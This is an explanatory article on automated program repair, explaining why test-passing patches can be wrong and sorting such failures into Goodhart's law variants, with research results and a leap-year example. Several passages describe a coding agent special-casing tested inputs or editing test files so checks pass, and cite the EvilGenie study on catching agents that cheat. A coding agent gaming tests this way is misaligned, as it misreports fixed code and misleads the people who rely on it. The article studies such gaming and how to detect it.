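# Restricting the search and strengthening the tests in automated program repair: which variants of Goodhart's law each addresses

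## How can a patch pass every test and still be wrong, and what are the two remedies?

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with the output the program should give. It searches through possible changes to the code and offers the programmer a change, or patch, that makes the program pass. Early tools evolved patches through random variation, others derive them with logic solvers, and the newest use large language models to write them. With all of these tools, a patch can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs, because a finite set of tests covers only a few of the inputs a program may meet.

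A wrong patch that passes every test is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people select on it. Passing the tests is the proxy that the repair tool selects on, and correct behaviour is the goal. The law is commonly divided into four variants (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and which of them applies depends on how the wrong patch came to pass the tests.

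### The repair loop

GenProg, one of the most studied repair tools, is based on genetic programming, a method that evolves programs by mutation, recombination and selection. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) describes its four-step procedure.

1. Locate the fault. The tool runs the program on the tests and records which statements each run visits. A statement that runs only in failing tests gets a weight of 1. A statement that also runs in passing tests gets a small weight, such as 0.01.
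2. Generate candidates. Guided by those weights, the tool deletes a statement, swaps it for another or inserts another after it. It invents nothing: every inserted statement comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it properly in another.
3. Run the suite. The tool compiles each variant, runs it on the tests and scores it by a weighted count of the tests it passes. High scorers are more likely to become parents of the next generation.
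4. Accept what passes. The search stops at the first variant that passes everything. The tool then strips out any edits that the tests do not need and hands over the rest.

Other test-based tools follow much the same outline, but differ in where they look, which edits they allow and how they score the results. A tool's candidate patches are the code changes it considers. Its search space is the set of patches it can produce, together with the order in which it tries them. The oracle is whatever determines whether the program's behaviour is right, which in GenProg is the test suite.

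Weimer and colleagues knew that a test suite can have too few tests to rule out a wrong patch. Their example is a program for the greatest common divisor that loops forever when the first number is zero. One variant drops the algorithm and prints the second number. It passes the test that the original program fails (0 and 55, answer 55), but for 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21. A test for that second pair is enough to eliminate this variant, but it is much harder to say how many tests would eliminate every such variant.

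### Three patches for a leap-year function

Suppose a leap-year function returns `year % 4 == 0`, which is true when the year is divisible by 4. It omits the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The three tests in its suite check for false for 2023, true for 2024 and false for 1900, and the function fails the last.

Suppose a repair tool considers three candidate patches. Patch A adds `and year != 1900`. Patch B adds `and year % 100 != 0`. Patch C adds the full rule, with both the 100 and 400 clauses.

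| Year | Right answer | Unpatched | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (tested) | false | false | false | false | false |
| 2024 (tested) | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1900 (tested) | false | true | false | false | false |
| 2000 (untested) | true | true | true | false | true |
| 2100 (untested) | false | true | true | false | false |

All three patches pass all three tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) call a patch plausible if it gives correct outputs on every input in the test suite used to accept it. A correct patch gives the intended behaviour on all intended inputs, tested or not. Only C is correct. A and B are overfitting patches, meaning they are plausible but wrong. The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where a model can fit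 its training data closely and do badly on new data.

Patch A corrects only the input in the failing test, so 1800 and 2100 are still wrong. Patch B corrects 1800 and 2100 but breaks 2000, which the original function got right. Over the centuries, B makes fewer errors than A. But in a payroll system that only handles dates between 1901 and 2099, the unpatched function makes no mistakes, patch A changes nothing, and patch B introduces an error. So whether an overfitting patch makes a program better or worse depends on which inputs matter, and three tests provide very little information about that.

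Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, found that tools that don't rely on random search also produce overfitting patches. Angelix, the main tool they studied, runs the program on the tests with a symbol in place of the suspect expression, works out what values the expression would need for the tests to pass, and has a solver construct an expression that meets those constraints. The patch provably satisfies the constraints, but they come from the same few tests. In a small example from the paper, an expression must yield 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both `y - x` and `x` do that, and nothing in the constraint favours either. Angelix breaks such ties by staying close to the original code, which is a sensible guess but can be wrong.

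### What happened with 998 student programs

Measuring how often plausible patches are wrong requires tests that were not used to make them. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used such tests to study repairs of 998 buggy programs that students had submitted in an introductory C course. The instructor's solutions to the six assignments were only 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's possible paths, to cover every branch of the instructor's solution. One suite guided the repair. The other served as held-out tests, meaning that the repair process had no access to their content or results until it had produced a patch.

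They ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, a simpler tool that tries random single edits, on the 778 programs that failed at least one instructor test. Each tool made twenty attempts per program at each of four suite sizes, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg produced a plausible patch for 59.9% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the tests in the evaluation suite.

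That figure can mislead, because the broken programs already passed many tests before repair. A before-and-after comparison is more informative, and it shows that for programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patch B has the same fault with the year 2000. Such breakage is a problem for automated repair in general, because mature software mostly works already.

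Larger samples of the instructor's suite gave significantly better patches, in the statistical sense, with both tools, though Smith and colleagues caution that none of the relationships they measured was strongly linear. The origin of the tests also had a large effect. When the researchers swapped the suites, using the generated tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to evaluate it, the patches did far worse. This is a little surprising, because the generated suite covered every branch of the reference solution.

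In one of their cases, a student's program for the median of three numbers failed one generated test out of six and one instructor test out of seven. Using the generated suite, GenProg inserted a line that amounts to "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". This rule is wrong in general, but only one of the six generated tests has a second number smaller than the first (2, 0, 1), and its median is the third number. The patched program therefore passed all six. On the instructor's suite, it fixed the one failure but broke two tests that had passed before. Even a suite that covers every branch of a reference solution can miss a wrong rule like this one.

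The students had worked under conditions similar to those of the repair tools, since the grading system told them only how many instructor tests they passed. Their final programs also tended to pass those tests and fail some of the generated ones, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between students and tools. The students may have used the pass count as their guide, or they may have misread the assignment; the data are not enough to tell which. Either way, having a human author does not guarantee that a program that passes its tests is correct, at least when the author is a beginner.

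GenProg trims its patches for tidiness, so Smith and colleagues compared trimmed and untrimmed versions to see whether smaller patches are safer. They found no detectable difference in the tests passed, although a special case for the tests might be expected to take extra code. The leap-year function suggests why. Patch A, the worst kind of special-casing, is a single short condition, and the correct patch is the longest of the three. Letting several patches for the same bug vote on each output also hardly helped.

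The 75% figure comes from twenty-line programs with suites of six to ten tests, so it is not a reliable estimate for commercial software, which is far larger. Smith and colleagues accepted this limitation because they needed many programs with two thorough test suites each, and large projects rarely have two.

More recent evidence suggests that newer repair systems have the same problem. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 33 studies of systems ranging from the classical tools to coding agents, which are language-model systems that edit whole repositories and run tests as they go. In one of those studies, models wrote patches for 449 tasks, and the researchers checked the patches first against machine-generated tests and then against withheld ones. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about a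 fifth) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (about a third) failed the withheld evaluation. Both models are old by now, and newer ones may do better. Another study took 877 patches that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software issues, and ran all the developers' available tests on them, which showed that 68 were wrong. These rates have different denominators, so averaging them would not be meaningful.

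### Two remedies and one identity

The first remedy, restricting the search, removes or down-ranks some kinds of candidate patch before they are tested. For the leap-year function, a rule against comparing the input with a single literal year would remove patch A. The second remedy, strengthening the oracle, changes what a patch must pass to be accepted, by adding tests, properties, comparisons or human review. A fourth test expecting true for 2000 would eliminate patch B, and a fifth expecting false for 2100 would eliminate patch A.

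A piece of counting connects the two. Suppose the searched set holds some correct candidates and some wrong ones, and the oracle accepts a certain share of each. Then, among the accepted patches:

odds of correct to wrong = (correct candidates ÷ wrong candidates) × (share of correct ones accepted ÷ share of wrong ones accepted)

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, and it holds for any repair tool and any tests. Restricting the search changes the first factor, the mix of correct and incorrect patches that reach the tests, while strengthening the tests changes the second, which measures how well they distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

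Suppose a tool searches 10,000 candidate patches, of which 2 are correct. Both correct patches pass the test suite, and so do 1% of the 9,998 wrong ones, or about 100. Although the suite rejects 99% of the wrong candidates, only 2 of the roughly 102 accepted patches are correct, about 2%, because there are so many more wrong candidates than correct ones.

Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of two classical repair tools, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong patches passing every test outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

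If a restriction on the search removes 90% of the wrong candidates and keeps both correct ones, about 1,000 wrong candidates remain. At the old pass rate of 1%, about 10 of them pass, so 2 of the 12 accepted patches, or 17%, are correct. Leaving the search alone and adding tests until only 0.1% of wrong candidates pass gives the same result. A tenfold improvement in either factor is a large gain, but five in six accepted patches are still wrong.

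A tool often stops at its first plausible patch instead of finding them all. If it tries candidates in random order, the chance that this patch is correct is the same 2 in 102, or 2 in 12 after either remedy. A tool that tries more likely fixes first can do better, so down-ranking unlikely candidates counts as a restriction even though it removes none of them.

The calculation also assumes that neither remedy removes a correct patch, but both can. A rule about permitted edits may exclude the only right fix. Wu and colleagues point out that if the candidates stay fixed and the tests are deterministic, adding tests can only preserve or shrink the set of accepted patches. A new test that expects the wrong answer can therefore remove a correct patch from that set. Only 2 of the 10,000 candidates were correct, and if the restriction had removed one of them, the result would have been 1 in 11.

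The restriction example also assumes that the 90% is removed evenly, so that the remaining wrong candidates pass at the same 1% rate as those removed. If the restriction instead removes only candidates that would have failed anyway, such as edits that crash the program at once, the tool searches about 1,000 wrong candidates instead of 9,998, but the same 100 still pass. The first factor has improved tenfold, the second has worsened tenfold, and the programmer is back to 2 correct patches in 102. The tool runs faster, but its patches are no more likely to be correct. For the same reason, the gains from the two remedies multiply only if neither remedy worsens the factor that the other improves. A restriction has to remove wrong candidates that would have passed. In the leap-year case these are A and B, which look much more like real fixes than most candidates in a search do.

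## Which variants of Goodhart's law can occur when patches are selected by tests?

Patches A and B passed the leap-year tests for different reasons, and a remedy that stops one may have no effect on the other. The four variants of Goodhart's law are names for such reasons.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant proposed that the law covers at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple formal model of each. In these models, a regulator (whoever uses the measure) cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and keeps every option whose M reaches some threshold. For a repair tool, the options are candidate patches, M is the share of tests passed, and the threshold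 is 100%.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the proxy M equals the goal G plus some error, which is modeled as normally distributed. An option with a very high M probably has a high G, but its error is probably positive too, so its G tends to fall short of its M. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of the work, uses basketball as an example. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as the best player, who is only 6'3".

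The shortfall depends on how noisy the proxy is. If the goal and the noise are independent and both normal, then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022):

expected goal = average goal + (proxy − average proxy) × goal variance ÷ (goal variance + noise variance)

If the goal has three times the variance of the noise, an option whose proxy is 4 points above average is, on average, 3 points above average on the goal. Options with a higher proxy are still better on average, but by less than the difference in proxy. Garrabrant therefore recommends choosing the option with the highest proxy and looking for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. For an unbiased estimate of how good the chosen option is, he suggests a second proxy whose error is independent of the first proxy's error. Held-out tests serve this purpose.

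Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches unusual options for which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8'11" and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough over the range where people checked it. For example, a straight line can fit a gentle curve well over a short stretch and miss badly further out. In a change of regime, the relationship between the goal G and the proxy M is itself different above some threshold a, with G = M + x up to a and G = M + y above it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

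To counter extremal Goodhart, Garrabrant suggests accepting a high proxy value rather than insisting on the highest, and staying near familiar options. One technique, quantilisation, chooses at random from, say, the top tenth of ordinary options. Another, regularisation, penalises extreme or complicated options.

Both effects seem to occur in an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They generated n answers with a language model and kept the one scored highest by a small reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. A larger reward model stood in for the people, which made true quality easy to measure. True quality followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection moved the output from what the language model normally writes. As d increases, quality rises and then falls. Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise can make quality lag behind the score,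 but it can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall, which the β term captures, is mostly extremal, because selection had reached answers unlike those in the small model's training data.

### Causal and adversarial Goodhart

In causal Goodhart, the regulator changes something instead of only choosing among existing options, as it did in the earlier variants. The change raises the proxy through a causal path that doesn't include the goal. Garrabrant's example is someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller.

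Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where a regulator can intervene. The first is a shared cause of the goal and the metric. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skill weakens the link between pupils' scores on two different tests, because that skill was part of what connected them. The regulator can also hold constant a variable on the path from the goal to the metric, so that the metric no longer responds to the goal. Finally, the regulator can set the metric directly, as a teacher does by changing the grades. Manheim and Garrabrant call this last case metric manipulation, and it matters most for program repair.

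Causal Goodhart requires an action that alters the system, such as killing birds to protect crops when the birds were also eating other pests. Manheim points out in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) that someone who only selects using a mistaken causal model gets regressional or extremal effects instead. Garrabrant advises selecting rather than intervening where possible, and gives choosing among algorithms by their results on test inputs as a safe case. Otherwise, he advises checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy.

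Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and prepares the options accordingly. In their model, the regulator's metric is G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is error, and the agent selects on its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero, the agent's metric is uncorrelated with its goal across all the options. Among the options the regulator picks, X tends to be high and the correlation becomes positive, so the regulator's choice serves the agent's goal.

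In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by rewarding the agent according to the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals. In the normal cobra effect, the agent then finds and changes another cause of the metric that had been constant or invisible. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects harder on the metric, which makes regressional or extremal effects worse.

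Garrabrant offers few defences against adversaries. One is to keep the proxy secret, which may work if the adversary isn't too capable. Another is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that the adversary has no room to attach anything to the winning option, but he says this is not a good plan.

### Selection when the score stops at 100%

Neither paper is about program repair, so applying the variants to repair and its two remedies is an inference from the definitions. The repair studies counted wrong patches but did not sort them by variant.

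The first difficulty in applying these variants to program repair is that a repair tool's score stops at 100%, where all plausible patches tie. In the usual picture of Goodhart's law, the score keeps rising while the goal falls behind. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a recent example. When a learned verifier picked the best of n answers, its score kept rising, but true quality peaked near n = 512 and had dropped to 0.10 by n = 2,048.

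*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) discusses ties of this kind, in which a proxy is flat in some dimensions because its designer left out something that matters. For example, a robot's reward may be the same whether or not it breaks a vase. The proxy then has far more best options than the goal has, and most of them are not best for the goal. The three leap-year tests check only 2023, 2024 and 1900, so the score doesn't depend on what a patch returns for any other year. Patches A, B and C differ only in what they return for those other years.

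The number of candidates can show how hard a tool is selecting when the score can't. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied language models that write program after program until one passes the unit tests. More attempts make a pass more likely, but they can't lower the chance that a passing program is wrong. Weaker models had higher rates of wrong passes, so in many cases a weak model with unlimited attempts would still be less accurate than a strong model with one.

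More attempts can still make the accepted patches worse on average, because they add patches for harder bugs. Take two bugs and a tool that draws candidates independently. On the easy bug, 10% of draws are correct and 1% are wrong but pass. On the hard bug, 0.1% are correct and 0.5% are wrong but pass. With one draw per bug, about 13% of the expected plausible patches are wrong, since nearly all of them come from the easy bug. With a thousand draws per bug, the tool almost always finds a plausible patch for both, and about 46% are wrong. The tool draws from the same distribution of candidates for each bug in both cases. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When they penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation.

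The candidates can also be unusual. A tool that starts with common edits and moves on to rarer ones will, if it runs long enough, consider code that no programmer would write. Permitting more kinds of edits has a similar effect. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) found that larger search spaces contain correct patches for more bugs but can lead a tool to find fewer correct patches.

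### Sorting the leap-year patches

Patch B, which treats every century year as a non-leap year, is a regressional case. The patch is not extreme, since many programmers half-remember the rule and would write exactly this. From 1601 to 2000 it gives one wrong answer, for the year 2000, so its true score over that range is 99.75%, while its test score is 100%. The scores differ through sampling luck, because the suite happens to contain no year divisible by 400.

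Patch A adds `and year != 1900`. Among programs that people ordinarily write, getting 1900 right is decent evidence of handling century years properly, because hardly anyone gets it right any other way. It stops being evidence when the tool searches over every possible comparison with every possible number, because many of those conditions fix only 1900. Patch A is then an example of extremal Goodhart, and whether a tool can produce it depends on the tool's search space. GenProg reuses statements from the same program, so it could produce Patch A only if the code already contained a similar comparison. A tool that builds conditions from the numbers in a failing test could produce it immediately.

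Patch D leaves the function alone and edits the test file so that the expected answer for 1900 is true. All three tests then pass. This is metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart, and is analogous to changing the grades.

Now suppose that patch A is written by a contractor who is paid for each closed ticket. The contractor sees that 1900 is the only failing year in the suite and adds a condition just for that year so that the tests pass. A coding agent with access to the tests could do the same. The code is identical to what the wide search produced, but the case is now adversarial, because the author wrote it to satisfy the tests and had a different goal from the person who will rely on them. Patch B would also become adversarial if its author knew the 400-year rule and left it out after seeing that no test required it. So the variant depends on how a patch was produced and can't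 be determined from the code alone.

### Four comparisons that tell the variants apart

If the variant depends on a patch's history, we can identify it by changing one part of that history at a time and checking whether fewer wrong patches are accepted. The definitions suggest four such comparisons, but these are also inferences and would need testing on real repair tools.

| Comparison | What changes | A drop in wrong patches points to |
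|---|---|---|
| Draw fresh tests | The sample of inputs, from the same source as before | Regressional |
| Limit the search to ordinary edits | The candidates, with the same tests | Extremal |
| Rerun accepted patches in an isolated harness | The test files and scripts, restored to originals that the patch can't alter | Causal |
| Hide the tests from the author | What the author knows about the grading | Adversarial |

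The harness comparison gives the clearest answer. The harness is the scripts and environment that run the tests and report the results. If a patch passes in its own environment but fails once someone restores the original test files, it passed because those files had been changed. With the original files restored, patch D fails, while A and B still pass.

Fresh tests are harder to interpret because they can expose A as well as B. A failure shows that the suite was too small a sample, but not how odd the patch is. The source of the tests also matters. A hundred random draws from the years 1601 to 2000 would miss B's single error 78% of the time, because only one of those 400 years triggers it. A tester choosing years by hand who thought of 1900 would probably think of 2000 fairly soon.

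Limiting the search can mislead if it also removes the correct patch, so the comparison has to count correct patches as well as wrong ones. Hiding the tests may lead even an honest author to write worse code, because the author uses tests to find out what the program should do. The sign of adversarial Goodhart is therefore special cases for the graded inputs that appear only when the author can see the tests, not a general change in quality.

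Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, used held-out tests, a language model judge and detection of edits to the test files to catch coding agents cheating on programming problems. They compared these checks with human review. The judge did very well on clear cases, while held-out tests added little, plausibly because an honest mistake and a deliberate special case can fail the same held-out test.

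The four drops will not add up to the total number of wrong patches, because more than one measure can stop the same patch. For example, both fresh tests and a ban on comparisons with a literal year can stop patch A. If its author could see the test suite while writing it, hiding the tests would probably have stopped it too.

### Objections to the four variants

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's proposal, disputes that regressional Goodhart is an instance of Goodhart's law. It argues that height was an imperfect measure of basketball ability before anyone selected on it, and is no worse a measure among tall players. Seven-foot players are still better on average than six-foot players, so the relationship between height and ability has not collapsed.

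When noise is mild, selecting harder on the proxy still seems to improve the goal. The formula from Gao and colleagues agrees, since the goal rises with the proxy throughout. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the effect depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. With normal noise, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly. If the noise follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, that correlation turns negative, and selecting harder on the proxy does harm. They suggest that even a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 may then be unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reaches a similar conclusion about heavy-tailed noise.

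In repair, the proxy and the goal are both shares of inputs handled correctly. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the error can't have a heavy tail. The objection therefore largely holds for patch B, and passing the tests remains evidence in a patch's favour. But the damage from a single wrong answer isn't bounded in this way, and patch B's fault affects users whether or not it counts as a case of Goodhart's law.

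The same response describes the adversarial category as a good one, though its author had earlier thought it too broad to be very useful and still finds it far broader than the others and worth subdividing. The category's definition also refers to agents, while the regressional and extremal definitions refer to statistics, a mismatch the author has largely come to accept. Manheim conceded in a reply that the category needed more work, and said that failures involving several agents reduce to single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His paper with Garrabrant already allows an adversary to work through regressional, extremal or causal effects, and Krakovna and Kumar likewise think an adversary can exploit any gap between proxy and goal. This suggests separating the mechanism from the way it comes about, which can be naive or adversarial, as *A Model of Goodhart's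 Law* (2024) does. That separation fits program repair better than a flat list of four variants. A wide search reaches patch A naively and the contractor reaches it adversarially, by the same extremal mechanism. Patch D could also arise naively, if a tool were allowed to edit the test files.

The distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart is the hardest to defend. Garrabrant counts many cases of overfitting in machine learning as extremal. Krakovna and Kumar also classify the flat proxy as extremal, under model insufficiency, which would make patch B extremal, though they say they are unsure where the boundary lies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the distinction to the one between interpolation and extrapolation, which supports calling B regressional, because B is well within the range of code that people write. The difference is one of degree, and reasonable people will classify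 some patches between A and B differently. Gao and colleagues also treat causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart, since both involve selecting on a feature that doesn't itself improve the goal. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which credits its ideas to a collaborator, Justin, presents a rival scheme that sorts failures by which part of a causal model someone got wrong. It has no separate category for adversaries and treats them as one more way for the world to differ from what the regulator learned.

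Researchers still use the four names. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) labels one of its theorems regressional, and *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) presents a result as a quantitative instance of the causal variant. This shows that the names are convenient, but not that they divide the cases correctly.

A better argument for keeping it is that different variants need different remedies. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of people periodically giving fresh feedback on the language model's latest answers, with the reward model learning from that feedback. Under some simplifying assumptions, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts that this would reduce the part of the loss they interpret as extremal, but not the regressional part. Similarly, among the leap-year patches, the ban on literal years stops only A, the extra test for 2000 stops only B, and neither affects a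 patch that can rewrite the expected answers.

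## What does restricting the search achieve, and against which variants?

A repair tool that can propose only sensible edits has fewer ways to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Researchers have tried to restrict tools to such edits by forbidding certain kinds of change, supplying templates for the permitted ones, first testing changes that resemble past human fixes, and preferring the smallest change that passes the tests. Most of the research described here dates from 2013 to 2016, before language models wrote patches. The tools of that period had search spaces that someone could list and count, which is much harder to do with a language model.

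### Forbidden edits

*Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) examines the patches that GenProg and SPR produced for a benchmark of real bugs, to find edits worth forbidding. SPR mostly adds or changes conditions in `if` statements. Every wrong patch had at least one of 14 simple features, and almost no correct patch had any. For example, 28% of GenProg's wrong patches deleted an `if` statement, and 39% of SPR's inserted a condition that is always false, so that a branch of the program never runs.

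Tan and colleagues condensed the 14 features into seven rules, which they call anti-patterns. A tool that follows them may not:

- delete a return, an exit call, an assertion or a call to an error function
- delete an `if` statement, a `switch` statement or a loop
- delete the only statement in a block
- delete an assignment to a variable that a later `if` statement checks
- delete the update of a variable that controls when a loop ends
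- insert a `return` or `goto` anywhere except at the end of a block
- insert a condition that is always true or always false

The tool checks each candidate against these rules before it runs any tests. *Anti-Patterns for Automatic Program Repairs* (Liu, 2016) shows what the ban on early returns can do, using two SPR patches for a bug in the php interpreter. The interpreter was wrongly printing an error message. One patch returns from the function just before the message, which also skips the code after it. The other patch is correct and suppresses only the message. SPR alone produced a wrong patch for this bug, but it produced a correct one when the rules were added.

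Tan and colleagues ran GenProg and SPR with and without the rules on 86 real bugs in 12 programs. They counted both how many patches were generated and how many were correct, treating a patch as correct only if it was nearly identical to the developers' fix.

| Tool | Correct patches | Wrong patches that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 3 | 73 |
| GenProg with the rules | 2 | 70 |
| SPR | 12 | 59 |
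| SPR with the rules | 13 | 57 |

The rules barely changed these totals, although they cut the number of candidates by 40% in GenProg and 28% in SPR. Both tools stop soon after they find a plausible patch. When a rule removes one wrong patch, the tool moves on to the next plausible one, which is usually also wrong.

Other measures improved more. When the rules changed GenProg's patch, the new patch altered the same line as the developers' fix for 15 bugs, compared with 1 for the old patch. Such a patch can show a programmer where to make the fix even if the change itself is wrong. The tools also ran faster.

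On the 49 bugs from the CoREBench benchmark, SPR produced 87 patches without the rules and 54 with them, and all 33 patches that the rules removed were wrong. This doesn't show that the rules spare correct patches, because neither tool found a correct patch for any of those bugs.

Other researchers later added the anti-patterns to a Java version of GenProg. On 14 bugs, the number of plausible patches fell from 67 to 29, and the average repair time fell by 22.6%. These results don't show how many of the 67 patches, or of the 29, were correct.

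Tan and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that forbids all deletions. For five CoREBench bugs, GenProg removed more of the program's functionality under this rule than under the seven anti-patterns, because it inserted early returns, which skip code without deleting it. When a rule restricts the form of an edit, the tool can still find another edit with the same effect.

### Fix templates

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches*, took the opposite approach and listed the edits a tool may make. They collected 62,656 human-written patches from Eclipse JDT, a set of Java development tools, and grouped similar ones. Eight common patterns covered almost 30% of the patches. They wrote ten templates from these patterns for their tool, PAR.

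Each template is a small editing program. The template for null checks first collects the object references in the suspect statement and stops if there are none. Otherwise it wraps the statement in an `if` that runs it only when every referenced object exists.

PAR produced patches for 27 of 119 bugs and GenProg for 16, but Kim and colleagues counted any patch that passed all the tests as a success, so these numbers don't measure correctness. They also asked 253 students and developers to compare patches from the two tools. The participants found PAR's more acceptable, but that doesn't measure correctness either. Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of “Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches”*, strongly disagreed with key points of the work, and Tan and colleagues cite him for the view that whether a fix is acceptable may be unanswerable.

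Tan and colleagues object that templates may restrict the search too much and make repairs overfit the templates. Suppose a program crashes because someone forgot to give a variable a value. A template that adds a null check around the crashing statement stops the crash, and the patch may pass the tests, but the program now skips work it should have done. A list of forbidden edits doesn't push the search towards particular kinds of patch in this way.

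The objection seems right. About 70% of the patches in Kim and colleagues' own collection fell outside the eight patterns. *History Driven Program Repair* (Le, Lo and Le Goues, 2016) gives an example from a Java mathematics library, where a function returned "not a number" instead of infinity. The developers replaced one return statement with another, and PAR has no template for that change. However, a similar worry applies to the anti-patterns. Tan and colleagues derived them from wrong patches that two tools produced on a benchmark, and the same benchmark supplied 37 of the 86 bugs in their evaluation.

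### Rankings learned from past fixes

Ranking candidates restricts the search without ruling any of them out. Prophet, a successor to SPR, learns its ranking from a collection of correct human patches. It describes each patch by a list of features, such as how the patch changes the code and how the surrounding program uses the values that appear in the patch. It gives each candidate a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Prophet sets the weights to make the human patches as probable as possible, and tests new candidates starting with the most probable.

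Le and colleagues used a simpler score. They gathered about 3,000 small bug fixes from more than 700 Java projects, counted how often each kind of edit occurred, and scored each candidate by the average frequency of its edits. In one of their examples, a program throws an exception when a product is greater than or equal to zero, but should do so only when it is greater than zero. Deleting the line that throws the exception makes the failing test pass, but programmers very rarely fix bugs that way, so this candidate gets a low score.

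Le and colleagues' tool uses the frequency score to choose which candidates to develop further, whereas GenProg uses test results. The tool keeps the tests for the final check, which puts less selection pressure on the test results. It correctly fixed 23 of 90 bugs, compared with 4 for PAR and 1 for GenProg. The ranking probably does not account for the whole gap, because Le and colleagues had to rebuild PAR themselves, gave each tool only one 90-minute attempt per bug, and allowed their own tool some kinds of edit that PAR lacked. They had also left out bugs they considered too hard for any current tool.

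### Preferring the smallest change

*DirectFix* (Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, 2015) looks for the repair that changes the program least. It treats the program as a circuit in which variables and constants feed into operators, and it writes the circuit and the tests as one logical formula. The solver must satisfy the formula's hard clauses, which encode the expected test results and the meaning of each operator. The soft clauses represent the program's existing connections, and the solver satisfies as many of them as it can. The resulting repair passes every test while cutting as few connections as possible.

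The preference for small changes rests on the hypothesis that simple repairs are less likely to alter behaviour that was already right. In one example, a function should report whether a character occurs in a string, but its loop stops one character too early. Its three tests search for `?` twice and `!` once, and all expect "true". One repair returns "true" whenever the character is `?` or `!`, which passes the tests but is useless for any other character. Changing `<` to `<=` in the loop also passes the tests, and this repair is smaller and correct.

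Mechtaev and colleagues tried DirectFix on 98 faulty versions of benchmark programs and 9 real bugs. It found a repair in 59% of cases, and 56% of those repairs were equivalent to the known correct fix. DirectFix produced more than three times as many equivalent repairs as SemFix, an earlier tool that ignores the size of a repair, and its repairs broke fewer tests outside the suite. But SemFix can change only one line at a time, so size is not the only difference between the tools.

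This is compatible with the finding by Smith and colleagues that trimming GenProg's patches had no detectable effect on quality. Trimming only removes unnecessary edits from a patch that the tool has already chosen, whereas DirectFix uses size to choose between different patches.

### What sixteen search spaces contained

Whether a restriction helps depends on what it leaves in the search space. Long and Rinard investigated this with 69 real bugs from eight large open-source programs, using 16 versions of the search space that SPR and Prophet share. The versions differ in how many suspect statements the tool may change (100, 200, 300 or 2,000), whether it may write a richer set of conditions, and whether it may replace a value with a small expression such as a sum. The standard version allows 200 statements and neither extension.

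In the standard version, each new condition tests whether a variable equals, or doesn't equal, a value it took while a failing test ran. For the leap-year function, this gives `year != 1900`, which is patch A. The richer conditions include `<` and `>`, so they would also allow `year > 1900`. That patch passes all three leap-year tests too, but gets every leap year before 1900 wrong.

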